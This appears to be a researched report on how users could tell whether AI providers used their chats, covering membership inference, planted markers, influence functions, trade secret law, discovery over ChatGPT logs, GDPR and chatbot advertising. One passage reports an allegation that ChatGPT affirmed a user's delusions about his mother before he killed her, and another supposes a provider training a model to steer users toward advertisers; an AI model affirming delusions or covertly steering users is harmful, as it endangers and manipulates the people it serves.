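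The scientists guided some parts of the work more than others. They chose reverse transcriptases as the test case. According to the technical report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, the agents then searched "without human intervention" and delivered their reports, after which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. If many specialists already knew about these enzymes, one of the authors might have heard about them from a colleague. There is no evidence that this happened, but a complete record of the prompts, including those from any trial runs, would show whether the agents received a hint.

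Yoon and colleagues argue from the agents' session transcripts that Claude found the system by looking directly at the DNA and recognising the unusual repeats. They link this behaviour to signals inside Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, that respond to repeated DNA. Zhang Mengran (2026) reports in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* that the agent then compared the find with known families, counted the repeats and searched the literature before passing the find to human reviewers.

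This is reasonably good evidence that the agent didn't just recite a description it had memorised. Training on the team's chats could still have made it more likely to examine one enzyme more closely than another, and the transcript wouldn't show this because it records only what the agent read and wrote. Anthropic could test for this influence by repeating the search several times with a model it had finished training before the team's first chat about the repeats. If that model often picked out ART as well, there would be little reason to think the chats had helped. A failure would be harder to interpret, since an older model may be worse at biology.

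### Testing whether a model has seen a text

A user who suspects that a provider trained on a conversation can sometimes test the model directly. Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. The simplest version uses the fact that training makes a model better at predicting the texts it was trained on. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. For a text of *n* tokens, the tester calculates

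loss = −(1/*n*) × [log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ]

where *p*₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token, *p*₂ the probability that it gave to the second, and so on. A low loss means that the text surprised the model very little, perhaps because it had seen the text before.

A model also predicts ordinary prose well, even prose it was not trained on. In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2024) tried to solve this by scoring only the least likely tokens in each text, because they expected an unseen text to usually contain a few words to which the model gives a very low probability. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that the test gives a randomly chosen training text a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Their method averaged about 0.72 on a set of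 Wikipedia articles.

Later work showed that the articles had made the task too easy. The unseen ones described more recent events, so a tester could often identify them from the dates. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Das, Zhang and Tramèr built simple classifiers that did not use the language model at all, yet beat the published tests on the popular benchmarks. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues removed most such clues by drawing seen and unseen texts from the same collection. They tried five tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters, and most settings gave results barely better than guessing. One reason was that unseen texts share many phrases with training texts, so the distinction between "seen" and "unseen" is itself unclear.

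In stronger tests, the tester trains some reference models with the text and some without it, then checks which group the suspect model resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) did this with models of up to 1 billion parameters in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. In realistic settings the AUC stayed below 0.7. Randomness in training also made many verdicts on individual texts so unstable that they were no better than a coin flip.

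A test with an AUC of 0.7 is of limited use for accusing a provider. If the scores of seen and unseen texts follow bell curves of the same width, and the tester sets the threshold so that only 1% of unseen texts test positive, the test will catch only about 6% of the texts the provider trained on. The founders would nearly always get a negative result, whether or not the provider had used their chats. They couldn't afford reference models, and they might not be able to run even the simplest test, because commercial chatbots usually don't show users the probabilities that the model assigns to a text of their choice.

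### Whether membership inference can prove anything

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. To persuade a third party, an accuser has to show that a positive result would be unlikely if the provider had not trained on the text. This requires knowing how the same model would have scored the text if the provider had left it out. Outsiders can't retrain a large model to find out, and they don't know what else was in the training data.

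Accusers therefore estimate the rate of false positives from other texts they believe the model wasn't trained on. But those texts may differ from the suspect text in ways that affect the score. If the founders compared their chats with notes they wrote a year later, for instance, the model might predict the chats more accurately only because the notes mention newer products. The researchers conclude that the usual tests can't prove a model was trained on a particular text, however well they perform on benchmarks.

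A single text gives only weak evidence that a model was trained on it. Dataset inference partly overcomes this by combining the evidence from a whole collection. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) combined several membership tests and compared a suspect collection with similar texts that the owner had kept private. The method distinguished the training portions of a large public dataset from the held-out portions, with no false positives. Its threshold was a p-value of 0.1, which in principle allows a false alarm in up to one in ten tests of data that was not used for training. That is a loose standard for a public accusation, though an accuser could use a stricter one.

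The comparison works only if the private texts are of the same kind as the suspect texts. A novelist might have unpublished chapters, but the founders have no second set of unsent chats about the same method. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* by training a text generator to produce the missing comparison set, then correcting for the remaining differences between real and generated text. In their experiments, the method detected training collections with few false positives. This only partly answers the objection, because a sceptic can still question whether the correction worked for the founders' chats.

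Zhang, Das and colleagues accept two kinds of evidence. The first is extraction, in which a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage that it could hardly have produced by chance. The founders could prompt the model with the opening words of their own chats, but Noor and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model rarely memorises text that appears only once in its training data. The second kind requires preparation.

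### Markers planted in advance

A user can test whether a provider trained on their chats by planting random text in them, much as mapmakers used to draw streets that didn't exist so that they could recognise copies. Suppose the founders generate 1,000 random strings, put one in their chats and keep the other 999 private. When the provider releases a new model, they measure its loss on all 1,000. If the provider didn't train on the chats, each string is equally likely to have the lowest loss, so the chance that the planted one does is 1 in 1,000. Because the founders chose the planted string at random, they know this false positive rate without knowing anything about the provider's data.

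A marker usually has to appear many times in a model's training data before it can be detected. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) studied strings that already occurred in the training data of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, and could reliably detect those that occurred at least 90 times. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) planted invented sentences in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Medium-length sentences that appeared 100 times couldn't be detected, while long sequences that appeared 1,000 times were detected with an AUC of 0.75.

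Coding tools might provide some of this repetition, because they can send the same project file to the model with hundreds of requests. But the provider would probably remove most of the duplicates before training, and might discard a meaningless string as noise.

A better marker looks like normal writing. In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) have a language model reword a document in several ways, with a hidden statistical pattern in each version. The owner publishes one version, keeps the others private, and later tests whether a suspect model predicts the published version better than the rest. In experiments with small models, the method detected test sets that appeared only once and made up less than 0.001% of the training data. Several weeks of the founders' chats might come to half a million tokens, which is 0.000005% of a ten-trillion-token training set, or about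 1/200 of that 0.001%.

Even a positive result would show only that the provider had trained on the chats, which its consumer terms may already allow. The founders would still have to show that this training led to the product. The markers that cereblab planted to test Grok Build had a similar limitation.

Markers can also help detect copying by people if the founders build them into the method. For example, their software could assume that a repair visit overruns by 17 minutes when 15 would work equally well. If the founders tossed a coin to make ten such choices, each between two equally good options, an independent product that faced the same choices would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten. This would catch a careless copyist, but someone who understood the rule and wrote new software for it would not reproduce the markers.

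### Tracing an answer back to its sources

Training-data attribution starts from something a model has produced and estimates which training texts contributed to it. The most direct method is to retrain the model without a text and see what changes, but this is far too expensive for a large model. Influence functions approximate the result:

influence of text *z* on answer *a* ≈ *g*(*a*) · *H*⁻¹ · *g*(*z*)

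Here *g*(*a*) is the direction of change in the model's weights that would make the answer more likely, and *g*(*z*) is the direction in which training on the text pushes the weights. *H* describes how sharply the model's errors change as the weights move, and its inverse, *H*⁻¹, adjusts for that. The influence is large when the two directions align, which means training on the text made the answer more likely.

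Influence functions are more promising than membership inference for showing that a method was taken, because the user's text and the model's answer don't need to share any words. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), mostly at Anthropic, applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. In small models, the most influential texts tended to share phrases with the answer, while in larger ones they were more often related to it in meaning.

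The training texts that most influenced an answer can still differ from the ones that supplied the idea. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues traced facts through the training data of a model with 8 billion parameters. The texts that most influenced an answer often didn't state the fact, and an ordinary keyword search was better at finding texts that did. A provider that ran such an analysis on the founders' rule might find that textbooks on logistics had influenced its model's answer most, even if the founders' chats had supplied the one new step.

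The analysis also requires the model's weights and training data. Only the provider of a commercial model has both, so the founders would have to trust the company they suspect, unless a rule required it to let outsiders check.

### Why a method is harder to trace than a text

All the membership tests check whether a model was trained on particular text. Cao argues that once a model has generalised a user's idea, no straightforward audit trail connects a later ability to the conversation that contributed to it. The founders also may not have the right text to test. If an annotator rewrote their explanation before training, or if the provider trained on code that the model had written for them, the model may have learned the rule from text they have never seen.

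The founders could test for the method itself by asking successive versions of the model the same question. Suppose an older version never suggests their rule in 100 attempts, and a version released after their chats suggests it 30 times. That would be worth investigating, but newer models are also better at solving problems in general. The founders could therefore put the same question to older and newer models from other providers. If those models had also started to suggest the rule, better reasoning or a newly published source would be a more likely cause than the chats.

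Testing a model cannot show whether the provider's staff used an idea. If a product manager read the founders' chats and described the rule to an engineer, the provider could build the product without any model learning from the chats. A test would then correctly find no trace of the idea in the model, even though the provider had used it. Cao proposes that providers record every step in the handling of an idea, including who reviewed it and whether it entered a dataset. This record would cover use by staff as well as training, but the provider would have to start keeping it before any dispute arose.

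### How much a resemblance should count

Without such records, the founders would have to rely on how closely the provider's product resembles their own. That resemblance is weaker evidence of taking if the provider was likely to come up with the same thing anyway.

Suppose that before seeing the product, a user thinks there is a 5% chance that the provider used their idea. If it did, there is a 90% chance that the product would match their method. If it didn't, there is a 10% chance that independent work would produce a match. These figures are invented, but the calculation works with any others. Out of 1,000 such cases, the provider would have used the idea in 50, and 45 of those would produce a match. Of the other 950, 95 would match through independent discovery. The provider would therefore have used the idea in 45 of the 140 matches, or 32%.

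The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of use after a match:

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.045 / 0.14 ≈ 32%

The match makes the founders' suspicion about six times as likely to be true, but it is still more likely to be false than true. In a crowded field, where independent work would produce a match 30% of the time, the probability that the suspicion is true falls to 0.045/0.33, or about 14%. Scheduling software is probably a crowded field, because many firms face the same problem and use the same standard techniques.

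An odd detail would be stronger evidence of copying than a good idea, because rivals often reach the same sensible solution independently but have little reason to make the same arbitrary choice. Suppose the provider's product also assumed the founders' arbitrary overrun of 17 minutes, and that this match had a 50% chance of occurring if the provider had copied them and a 0.1% chance if it hadn't. If the probability of copying again started at 5%, the match would raise it to about 96%.

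In the enzyme dispute, the close resemblance between the two findings is weaker evidence than it may seem. The repeats are part of the viruses' DNA, so any two teams that found the system independently would describe the same enzyme with the same pattern beside it. Mestre would have had much better evidence if an agent had called the enzymes "jumbotrons", because his team coined that name. Shipman says many researchers know about these systems, which would make independent discovery more likely, as would the scale of a search that began with more than 200,000 enzymes. The chats may still have played a part.

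The answer also depends heavily on how likely someone thought it was that the idea was taken before considering the match. If the chance of an independent match is 10%, someone who trusted Anthropic's denial and started at 1% would end at about 8%. Someone who started at 20%, perhaps because the denial seemed too vague, would end at 69%. They could agree on all the published findings and still disagree about what happened. Anthropic holds the training data and the access logs, either of which could bring their estimates much closer together.

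## What can a user claim in court, and who holds the records?

A lawsuit is the most direct way to make a provider hand over training data and access logs. In US courts this happens in discovery, when each side can demand relevant records from the other. But the founders would reach discovery only if their complaint described a plausible legal wrong. US law doesn't protect business ideas as such, so they would have to bring their claim under copyright, trade secret or contract law.

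### Copyright covers the wording, not the method

Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, and US law explicitly excludes methods and processes. The founders own the copyright in the explanations and code they wrote. A provider that copied that code into its own planning tool would infringe unless the licence in its terms covered the copying, but it would not infringe by writing new code for the same scheduling rule.

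Copyright may not cover all of the founders' code either. US law requires a human author, and the founders kept the eighth version of the rescheduling routine, which the model wrote. They could claim the parts they wrote or rearranged themselves, but probably not the rest.

Courts are still deciding whether AI companies may train on copyrighted text without permission. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 over the use of its articles, and OpenAI relies on fair use, a US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. The publishers, who assert rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a ruling on 2 November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). A victory for the publishers would do little for the founders, because the Times never agreed to let OpenAI train on its articles, whereas the founders accepted terms that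 permit training on their chats unless they opt out.

A patent can protect a method, but US courts often reject patents on software that automates a business practice, and the application would normally make the method public.

### Does telling a chatbot destroy a trade secret?

Trade secret law suits the founders better, because a method can be a trade secret. As Dinneen and Vagle explain, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must be valuable because others don't know it. Independent discovery is lawful, so the founders would lose if the provider had worked out the rule by itself.

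On 5 January 2026 a federal court in California ruled on a claim much like theirs. Rebecca Trinidad, who represented herself, accused OpenAI of taking frameworks for AI development that she had created while using ChatGPT. According to an article from EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, the court dismissed her trade secret claim with prejudice, so she can't bring it again. She hadn't alleged that she took reasonable measures to protect the frameworks, and she had shared them with OpenAI by developing them in ChatGPT. Legal Era's *Steering Emerging Growth in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* adds that the court applied a principle from an older Supreme Court case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, that people who reveal a trade secret to someone with no duty to keep it confidential lose their property right in it.

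IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) calls this the first decision to address the question directly. The precedent is limited because it comes from a single trial court and no lawyer argued the user's side. But its reasoning applies closely to the founders' individual subscriptions, because the consumer terms don't promise them confidentiality. Switching off training would show that the founders had taken some care, but it restricts only one use of their chats and doesn't oblige the provider to keep them secret.

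Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Secret Safe with AI* (2026) likewise finds that courts have been strict with people who voluntarily disclose information to public AI tools. It also finds that claiming to own the output did not protect one consumer's secret. But the law firm calls the analysis "fact-specific" because it depends on the platform's terms, technical set-up and confidentiality controls.

Losing the secret could also hurt the founders in disputes that don't involve AI companies. If a former employee took the method to a rival, the rival's lawyers could argue that it stopped being a secret when the founders typed it into a consumer chatbot. That would be a harsh result, because rivals can't read the founders' chats. For the same reason, disclosure to a chatbot is not much like posting a secret on the internet, though IPWatchdog notes that commentators had compared the two. A court could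 sensibly reject a claim against the provider and still protect the method against a thief, but the principle the California court applied doesn't clearly make that distinction.

Judges have also disagreed about how confidential chatbot conversations are in other settings. In February 2026, a federal court in New York held that a defendant's exchanges with an AI tool were not privileged. McGuireWoods' *When AI Isn't Privileged* (2026) explains that the court looked to the provider's privacy policy and the user's acceptance of it. In June, a New York state judge quashed a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records because they contained the user's legal research and preparation for a lawsuit, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026). Both cases concern what an opponent in court may read, so neither settles what happens to a trade secret.

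Business terms put a customer in a much stronger position. Anthropic owes its business customers a duty of confidentiality, the kind of duty that was missing in Trinidad's case. If the founders had used the API from the start, they could cite their contract as a reasonable measure to protect secrecy. Switching to the API later would protect their new work, but it wouldn't restore the secrecy of what they had already typed under consumer terms.

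### Saying exactly what the secret is

The founders would also have to define their secret precisely. The federal appeals court in Chicago decided *Next Payment Solutions v. CLEAResult* in 2026. The plaintiff had built a customised appointment-scheduling tool for another company (Thompson Hine, *Trade Secret Quarterly*, 2026). The plaintiff lost because it hadn't shown that its information qualified as a trade secret. The trial court had compared describing what software does without disclosing its methods to reporting the theft of a secret apple pie recipe without identifying the recipe (JD Supra, *February Trade Secrets Litigation Brief*).

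The founders would therefore have to write down which visits their rule moves, in what order and under what conditions, rather than just claim "our way of rearranging the day". A court can keep that document out of public view, but the provider's lawyers and experts would read it and could use a precise description to search textbooks for the same rule. Plaintiffs may at least get time to refine their description. Thompson Hine reports that in another case an appeals court said disputes over such descriptions should normally wait for summary judgment (a decision without a trial) or the trial itself.

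Much of what the founders revealed may be valuable without being a trade secret. Dinneen and Vagle point out that the value of a firm's AI use may come from a mass of ordinary knowledge about how the firm works, little of which is secret. The law can protect a collection of known facts, but only if the collection is valuable because it is secret.

If the founders won, a court could order the provider to stop using the method and delete the stored chats. Removing the method from a trained model would be much harder. Dinneen and Vagle think a judge would be unlikely to order a whole model deleted over one customer's secret, but might make the provider pay a royalty.

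### What the business contracts leave open

To win a contract claim, the founders would need to show only that the provider had broken a promise, not that their method was secret or original. But their individual plans give them few promises to rely on. They would have a claim if they had opted out and the provider had trained on their chats anyway, but OpenAI's consumer terms cap its liability at the greater of $100 and the fees the user paid over the previous 12 months. For someone on a $20-a-month plan, that is $240.

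Business customers have stronger promises, though the wording leaves gaps. As Dinneen and Vagle reported in August 2026, OpenAI promises not to use "Customer Content" to "develop or improve the Services" unless the customer explicitly agrees. Anthropic promises not to "train models" on it. Both companies define Customer Content as inputs and outputs, meaning roughly what the customer submits and what the service returns. On a plain reading, the two promises treat several uses differently:

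| What the provider does with a business customer's prompts | OpenAI's promise on development | Anthropic's promise on training |
|---|---|---|
| Trains its main model on them | Breach | Breach |
| Builds a test from the customer's hardest problems | Probably a breach if the test helps improve a product; unclear for an internal model | No breach, because testing isn't training |
| Trains a separate safety filter on them | Unclear whether the filter is part of "the Services" | Breach if the filter counts as a "model" |
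| Counts topics across many customers | Unclear whether the counts are still "Customer Content" | No breach |
| Uses them to plan a new product | Unclear whether a new product belongs to "the Services" | No breach |

Anthropic's promise on training looks weak here, but its contract has a separate duty of confidentiality, which Dinneen and Vagle don't discuss. Under that duty, Anthropic could hardly justify reading the founders' prompts to design a rival planning tool. It probably couldn't turn their scheduling problems into a test either, unless it could show that it needed the test to provide the service.

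The duty of confidentiality still covers only Customer Content, and it is unclear how far that includes data the provider derives from it. A summary that an internal system writes about a customer's prompts is not obviously a "response" to that customer. If the summary revealed the scheduling rule, a court would probably treat it as confidential anyway, because otherwise the provider could escape its duty by paraphrasing. A count showing that 4,000 firms had asked about rescheduling would reveal nobody's secret, so the founders would have little basis for a complaint. Records of when and how heavily a firm uses the model are harder to classify, and Dinneen and Vagle doubt that they are "submissions" by the customer.

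One recommendation is to define Customer Content to include anything the provider infers or synthesises from a customer's use. The contract would also list the provider's permitted uses of that content and forbid all others, so that it would cover training techniques nobody had foreseen. Providers have a legitimate reason to resist, because they might have to renegotiate before using data for a new kind of security check. A bank may have enough bargaining power to insist on these terms, but a two-person firm doesn't, and may not know what terms other customers have obtained.

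### Deletion, arbitration and cost

To prove that a provider broke its promise, a customer needs evidence from inside the company. But a court can dismiss a weak complaint before the customer can obtain that evidence through discovery, as happened to Trinidad. To avoid dismissal, the founders would need facts that make their suspicion plausible, such as an odd detail that appears in both products. Statistical tests of the model would rarely help when only one firm's chats are at issue.

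Deleting chats protects privacy, but founders who do it as a precaution may destroy the best proof that the provider received their method. Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, says in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that the company normally removes deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days, and API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days. It is safer for founders to save a dated copy first. A company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must keep relevant records, so a founder's lawyer would want to notify the provider early.

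Some customers can't choose how much the provider stores. According to Dinneen and Vagle, Anthropic does not offer its Fable 5 model to organisations that use zero data retention. Anthropic says it needs the data for safety work and does not train on it.

Contracts can also keep a dispute out of court. OpenAI's terms for US consumers require most disputes to go to binding arbitration, where a private arbitrator replaces the judge. They also bar users from joining class actions. Users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of creating an account, though few people are likely to think about a lawsuit that early. The terms make an exception for court orders to stop the misappropriation of intellectual property, so the founders might ask a judge to halt a product but have to seek damages in arbitration.

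Arbitration can be quicker and cheaper than court. But arbitrators usually allow less discovery, and they work in private, so other users may learn nothing from a case. Expert work is expensive, and the ban on class actions means the founders would have to pay by themselves for an expert to search a provider's training data. In a class action, a thousand firms could share that cost.

Litigation against OpenAI gives some idea of the cost. By July 2026, the Times had spent more than $28 million on its cases against AI companies, including one against the search company Perplexity (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). By November 2024, lawyers for the Times and other newspapers had spent over 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data. OpenAI's engineers then accidentally erased evidence the lawyers had gathered (TechYes, *OpenAI accidentally erases potential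 evidence in training data lawsuit*, 2024). The founders' case would be smaller, but some of the technical work would be similar.

### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The news organisations also wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs, to find out how often it reproduced their articles. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve all of them. She asked whether it could set aside the chats that users wanted deleted, or make them anonymous. On 13 May she found that OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do this without a court order. She ordered it to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

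According to Lightcap, the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and ordinary API use, but not Enterprise and Edu customers or API customers with zero data retention. EFF, a digital rights group, objected that the order disregarded the privacy rights of millions of users. In June, District Judge Sidney Stein left it in place. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) quotes his finding that it was a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. People also delete chats for many innocent reasons, and the order overrode their deletions along with any that may have been meant to hide infringement.

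OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025. After that, it still kept some data from April to September 2025, excluding conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI says only a small, audited legal and security team can access this data, and only to meet legal obligations. If the founders are in the United States and deleted a chat in June 2025, OpenAI may have kept a copy for much longer than they expected.

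The two sides also argued over how many conversations the plaintiffs could examine. The news organisations first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion, later asked for 120 million, and then accepted 20 million. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample with identifying details removed. OpenAI (2025) filed a brief asking Stein to overturn her decision, arguing that the users had no part in the case and no chance to object. It also pointed out that removing names and account numbers doesn't remove private content, such as confidential source code or a proprietary trading strategy.

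OpenAI proposed a narrower search. The plaintiffs had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200, were directly relevant. OpenAI offered to find these with search terms and by matching sequences of words, and to describe the rest with automated classifiers. It added that the Times had so far withheld its own staff's chatbot logs because they contained private information.

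OpenAI's privacy argument is serious, and the founders would have good reason to support it, because the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts could read their scheduling method if their chats were in the sample. But the proposed search had weaknesses. Matching sequences of words finds copied passages more reliably than close paraphrases. OpenAI also relied on the fact that people mostly use ChatGPT for purposes unrelated to the news, and the plaintiffs could properly check how the classifiers had categorized those uses only by reading some of the conversations.

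Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). OpenAI had cited an earlier case about wiretapped phone calls. Stein thought those callers had much stronger privacy interests because investigators had recorded them secretly, while ChatGPT users had given OpenAI their conversations voluntarily, Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains. He also agreed with Wang that conversations containing no news articles could be relevant to fair use. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs that predate its filter against reproducing protected text, Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports.

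The parties also dispute what OpenAI can search. OpenAI said it compresses old logs for storage and can't search them without decompressing them first. MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI* reports the plaintiffs' allegation that, after the Times sued, OpenAI compressed tens of billions of logs on 24 occasions, making them "functionally unavailable".

On 9 July 2026, the New York Times and its co-plaintiffs asked the court to sanction OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that 17 media organisations are behind the filing. They allege that OpenAI misrepresented its ability to search its training data, and that it already had searchable logs with identifying details removed. They say this emerged only when they questioned an OpenAI witness for a second time, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion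 by New York Times* (2026). OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to Free Speech Center's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI accused the plaintiffs of trying to "rewrite history" and said it had spent millions of dollars on discovery.

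These are one side's allegations, and OpenAI may turn out to be right. But in the third year of their case, well-funded plaintiffs were still arguing about what OpenAI could find in its own systems. Smaller plaintiffs would have even more trouble checking a provider's statement that a search was impossible.

The founders could ask for much less than the Times did. They would want the records of their own accounts, the product team's notes, and a search of the training data for their own text. None of this requires strangers' conversations, so OpenAI's privacy argument would have little force. The provider could instead object that its datasets and product plans are trade secrets. Courts often restrict such documents to lawyers and outside experts, so the founders might have to pay a lawyer or expert to read notes they couldn't see themselves.

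### When the user has died

Families can also struggle to get chat records when a chatbot may have contributed to a death. In 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had affirmed Soelberg's beliefs that his mother was monitoring him and had tried to poison him (Fortune, 2025). The publicly available chats contain no specific discussion of him killing himself or his mother. The estate says OpenAI refused to give it the full history, which could show what else ChatGPT told him.

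The refusal leaves OpenAI, a defendant, in control of some of the most important evidence. But Adams was not the account holder, and a provider has good reason not to release one person's conversations to another person's relatives on request. Soelberg's estate has also sued. MLex's *OpenAI must face US claims over woman's death, plaintiff says* (2026) reports that Adams's estate argued the two cases concern separate injuries. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit over the deaths or to pause it while a parallel state case continued. If either case reaches discovery, the lawyers can demand the full history.

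Relatives who don't sue have fewer options. In *Ajemian v. Yahoo!* (2017), the highest court in Massachusetts held that federal privacy law didn't stop Yahoo from giving a dead man's emails to his estate's representatives, if they could lawfully consent for him. But the ruling only allowed Yahoo to share the emails and didn't require it to, as veda.ng, a personal website, points out. The site adds that ChatGPT has no tool for giving an executor access, and that permission in a will to read someone's email doesn't automatically cover their chats. If one of the founders died, the other might be unable to recover months of work from the dead founder's individual account.

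### What European users can ask for

People in the European Union can obtain some records without suing. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles them to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The company must also tell them why it uses the data, who has received it and how long it expects to keep it. It normally has a month to reply, the first copy is free, and the person doesn't have to give a reason. Only individuals have this right, not companies, but a founder's chats would usually count as personal data because they are linked to the founder's account. The right doesn't cover the data of people who have died, because the GDPR protects only the living.

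Users can also use the right to find out whether staff have looked at their data. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, Pankki S, the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer could learn when and why the bank's employees had consulted his data, though not normally who they were. Since OpenAI says it logs such access, a founder in the EU could ask when and why its staff opened a particular chat. The answer could show that somebody had an opportunity to read the scheduling method, but not what they did with it.

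Article 15 is less useful for learning about training. A provider that trains on a user's chats must disclose training as one of its purposes, but that adds little to the privacy policy. It is less clear that the provider must say whether a specific conversation went into a specific model. Once it has separated chats from accounts, it may be able to show that it can no longer tell whose they are, and the GDPR doesn't require it to keep identifying details just to answer such requests. The founder could then supply the original text and ask the provider to search for it.

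The provider could still withhold some details to protect trade secrets or other people's privacy, but it couldn't refuse the whole request on those grounds. Even a full answer would not show how a chat had influenced a model, and Article 15 doesn't give users a right to a product team's notes.

With business accounts, by contrast, the customer usually decides how to use the personal data and the provider processes it on the customer's behalf, so the customer has to answer Article 15 requests. A founder would be sending the request to their own company, and would need a contractual right to get records from the provider.

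## How can a provider profit from what consumers reveal?

A provider can profit from a conversation that contains no business idea. Suppose one of the founders also uses a chatbot at home, on a free plan, and asks for the quickest way to reach a funeral abroad. The question reveals a destination, a deadline and a reason to pay a high price. The provider could sell an airline advertising space below the answer, recommend a more expensive flight in return for a commission, or help a seller set a price for this particular traveller. The advertisement might help the founder if it showed a faster route, but the paid recommendation and the personalised price are more likely to cost the founder money.

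### What a model can infer from ordinary text

People also reveal things they never state. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave language models comments from 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer personal attributes such as age, sex, income and location. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and its top three guesses included the right answer about 95% of the time. One comment mentioned waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre typical of Melbourne, which suggested the user's location.

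Human readers produced the answer key by studying the same users' profiles, so the test measured the model's agreement with careful readers, not with facts the users had confirmed. The model's low cost matters more commercially. It did the work for about a hundredth of what people would have cost, and no company could afford to have staff profile hundreds of millions of users.

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that inferred each user's demographics, interests and personality from at most 30 minutes of conversation. It then used this profile to choose products to advertise.

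### How advertising in ChatGPT works

OpenAI began showing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026 to logged-in adults on the Free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan (OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). By 21 October it had extended them to 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). Some people who aren't logged in now see ads too. Subscribers to Plus, Pro and the business plans don't, so the founders would see none in a Plus account they used for work.

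The ads usually appear below an answer, with a label. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says the system chooses them based on the topic of the current chat and basic facts such as general location and language. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats, the "memories" ChatGPT has saved, and which ads the user has clicked or hidden. In February OpenAI said it would put the most relevant ad first. The help page now says that advertisers' bids count as well.

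ChatGPT ads came to much of Europe in late August with tighter limits. OpenAI does not initially personalise them in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads*. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that users will get a choice before personalisation begins.

OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It runs the ads on separate systems, and by default the model can't see which ad a user is getting. This safeguard keeps the model from slipping praise for that ad into its answer, but it wouldn't stop a provider from training its model to lead people towards subjects that attract advertisers. There is no sign that OpenAI has done this, but outsiders would struggle to detect it.

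OpenAI also says that it never gives advertisers users' chats or memories, only totals such as views and clicks. But an airline that aimed an ad at people arranging urgent travel could still guess why the founder had clicked through to its website. Information also flows from advertisers to OpenAI. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) describes a "Pixel" and a "Conversions API", tools of a kind that advertisers use to report visits and purchases to an advertising platform. OpenAI could therefore learn what people bought after discussing the purchase with ChatGPT.

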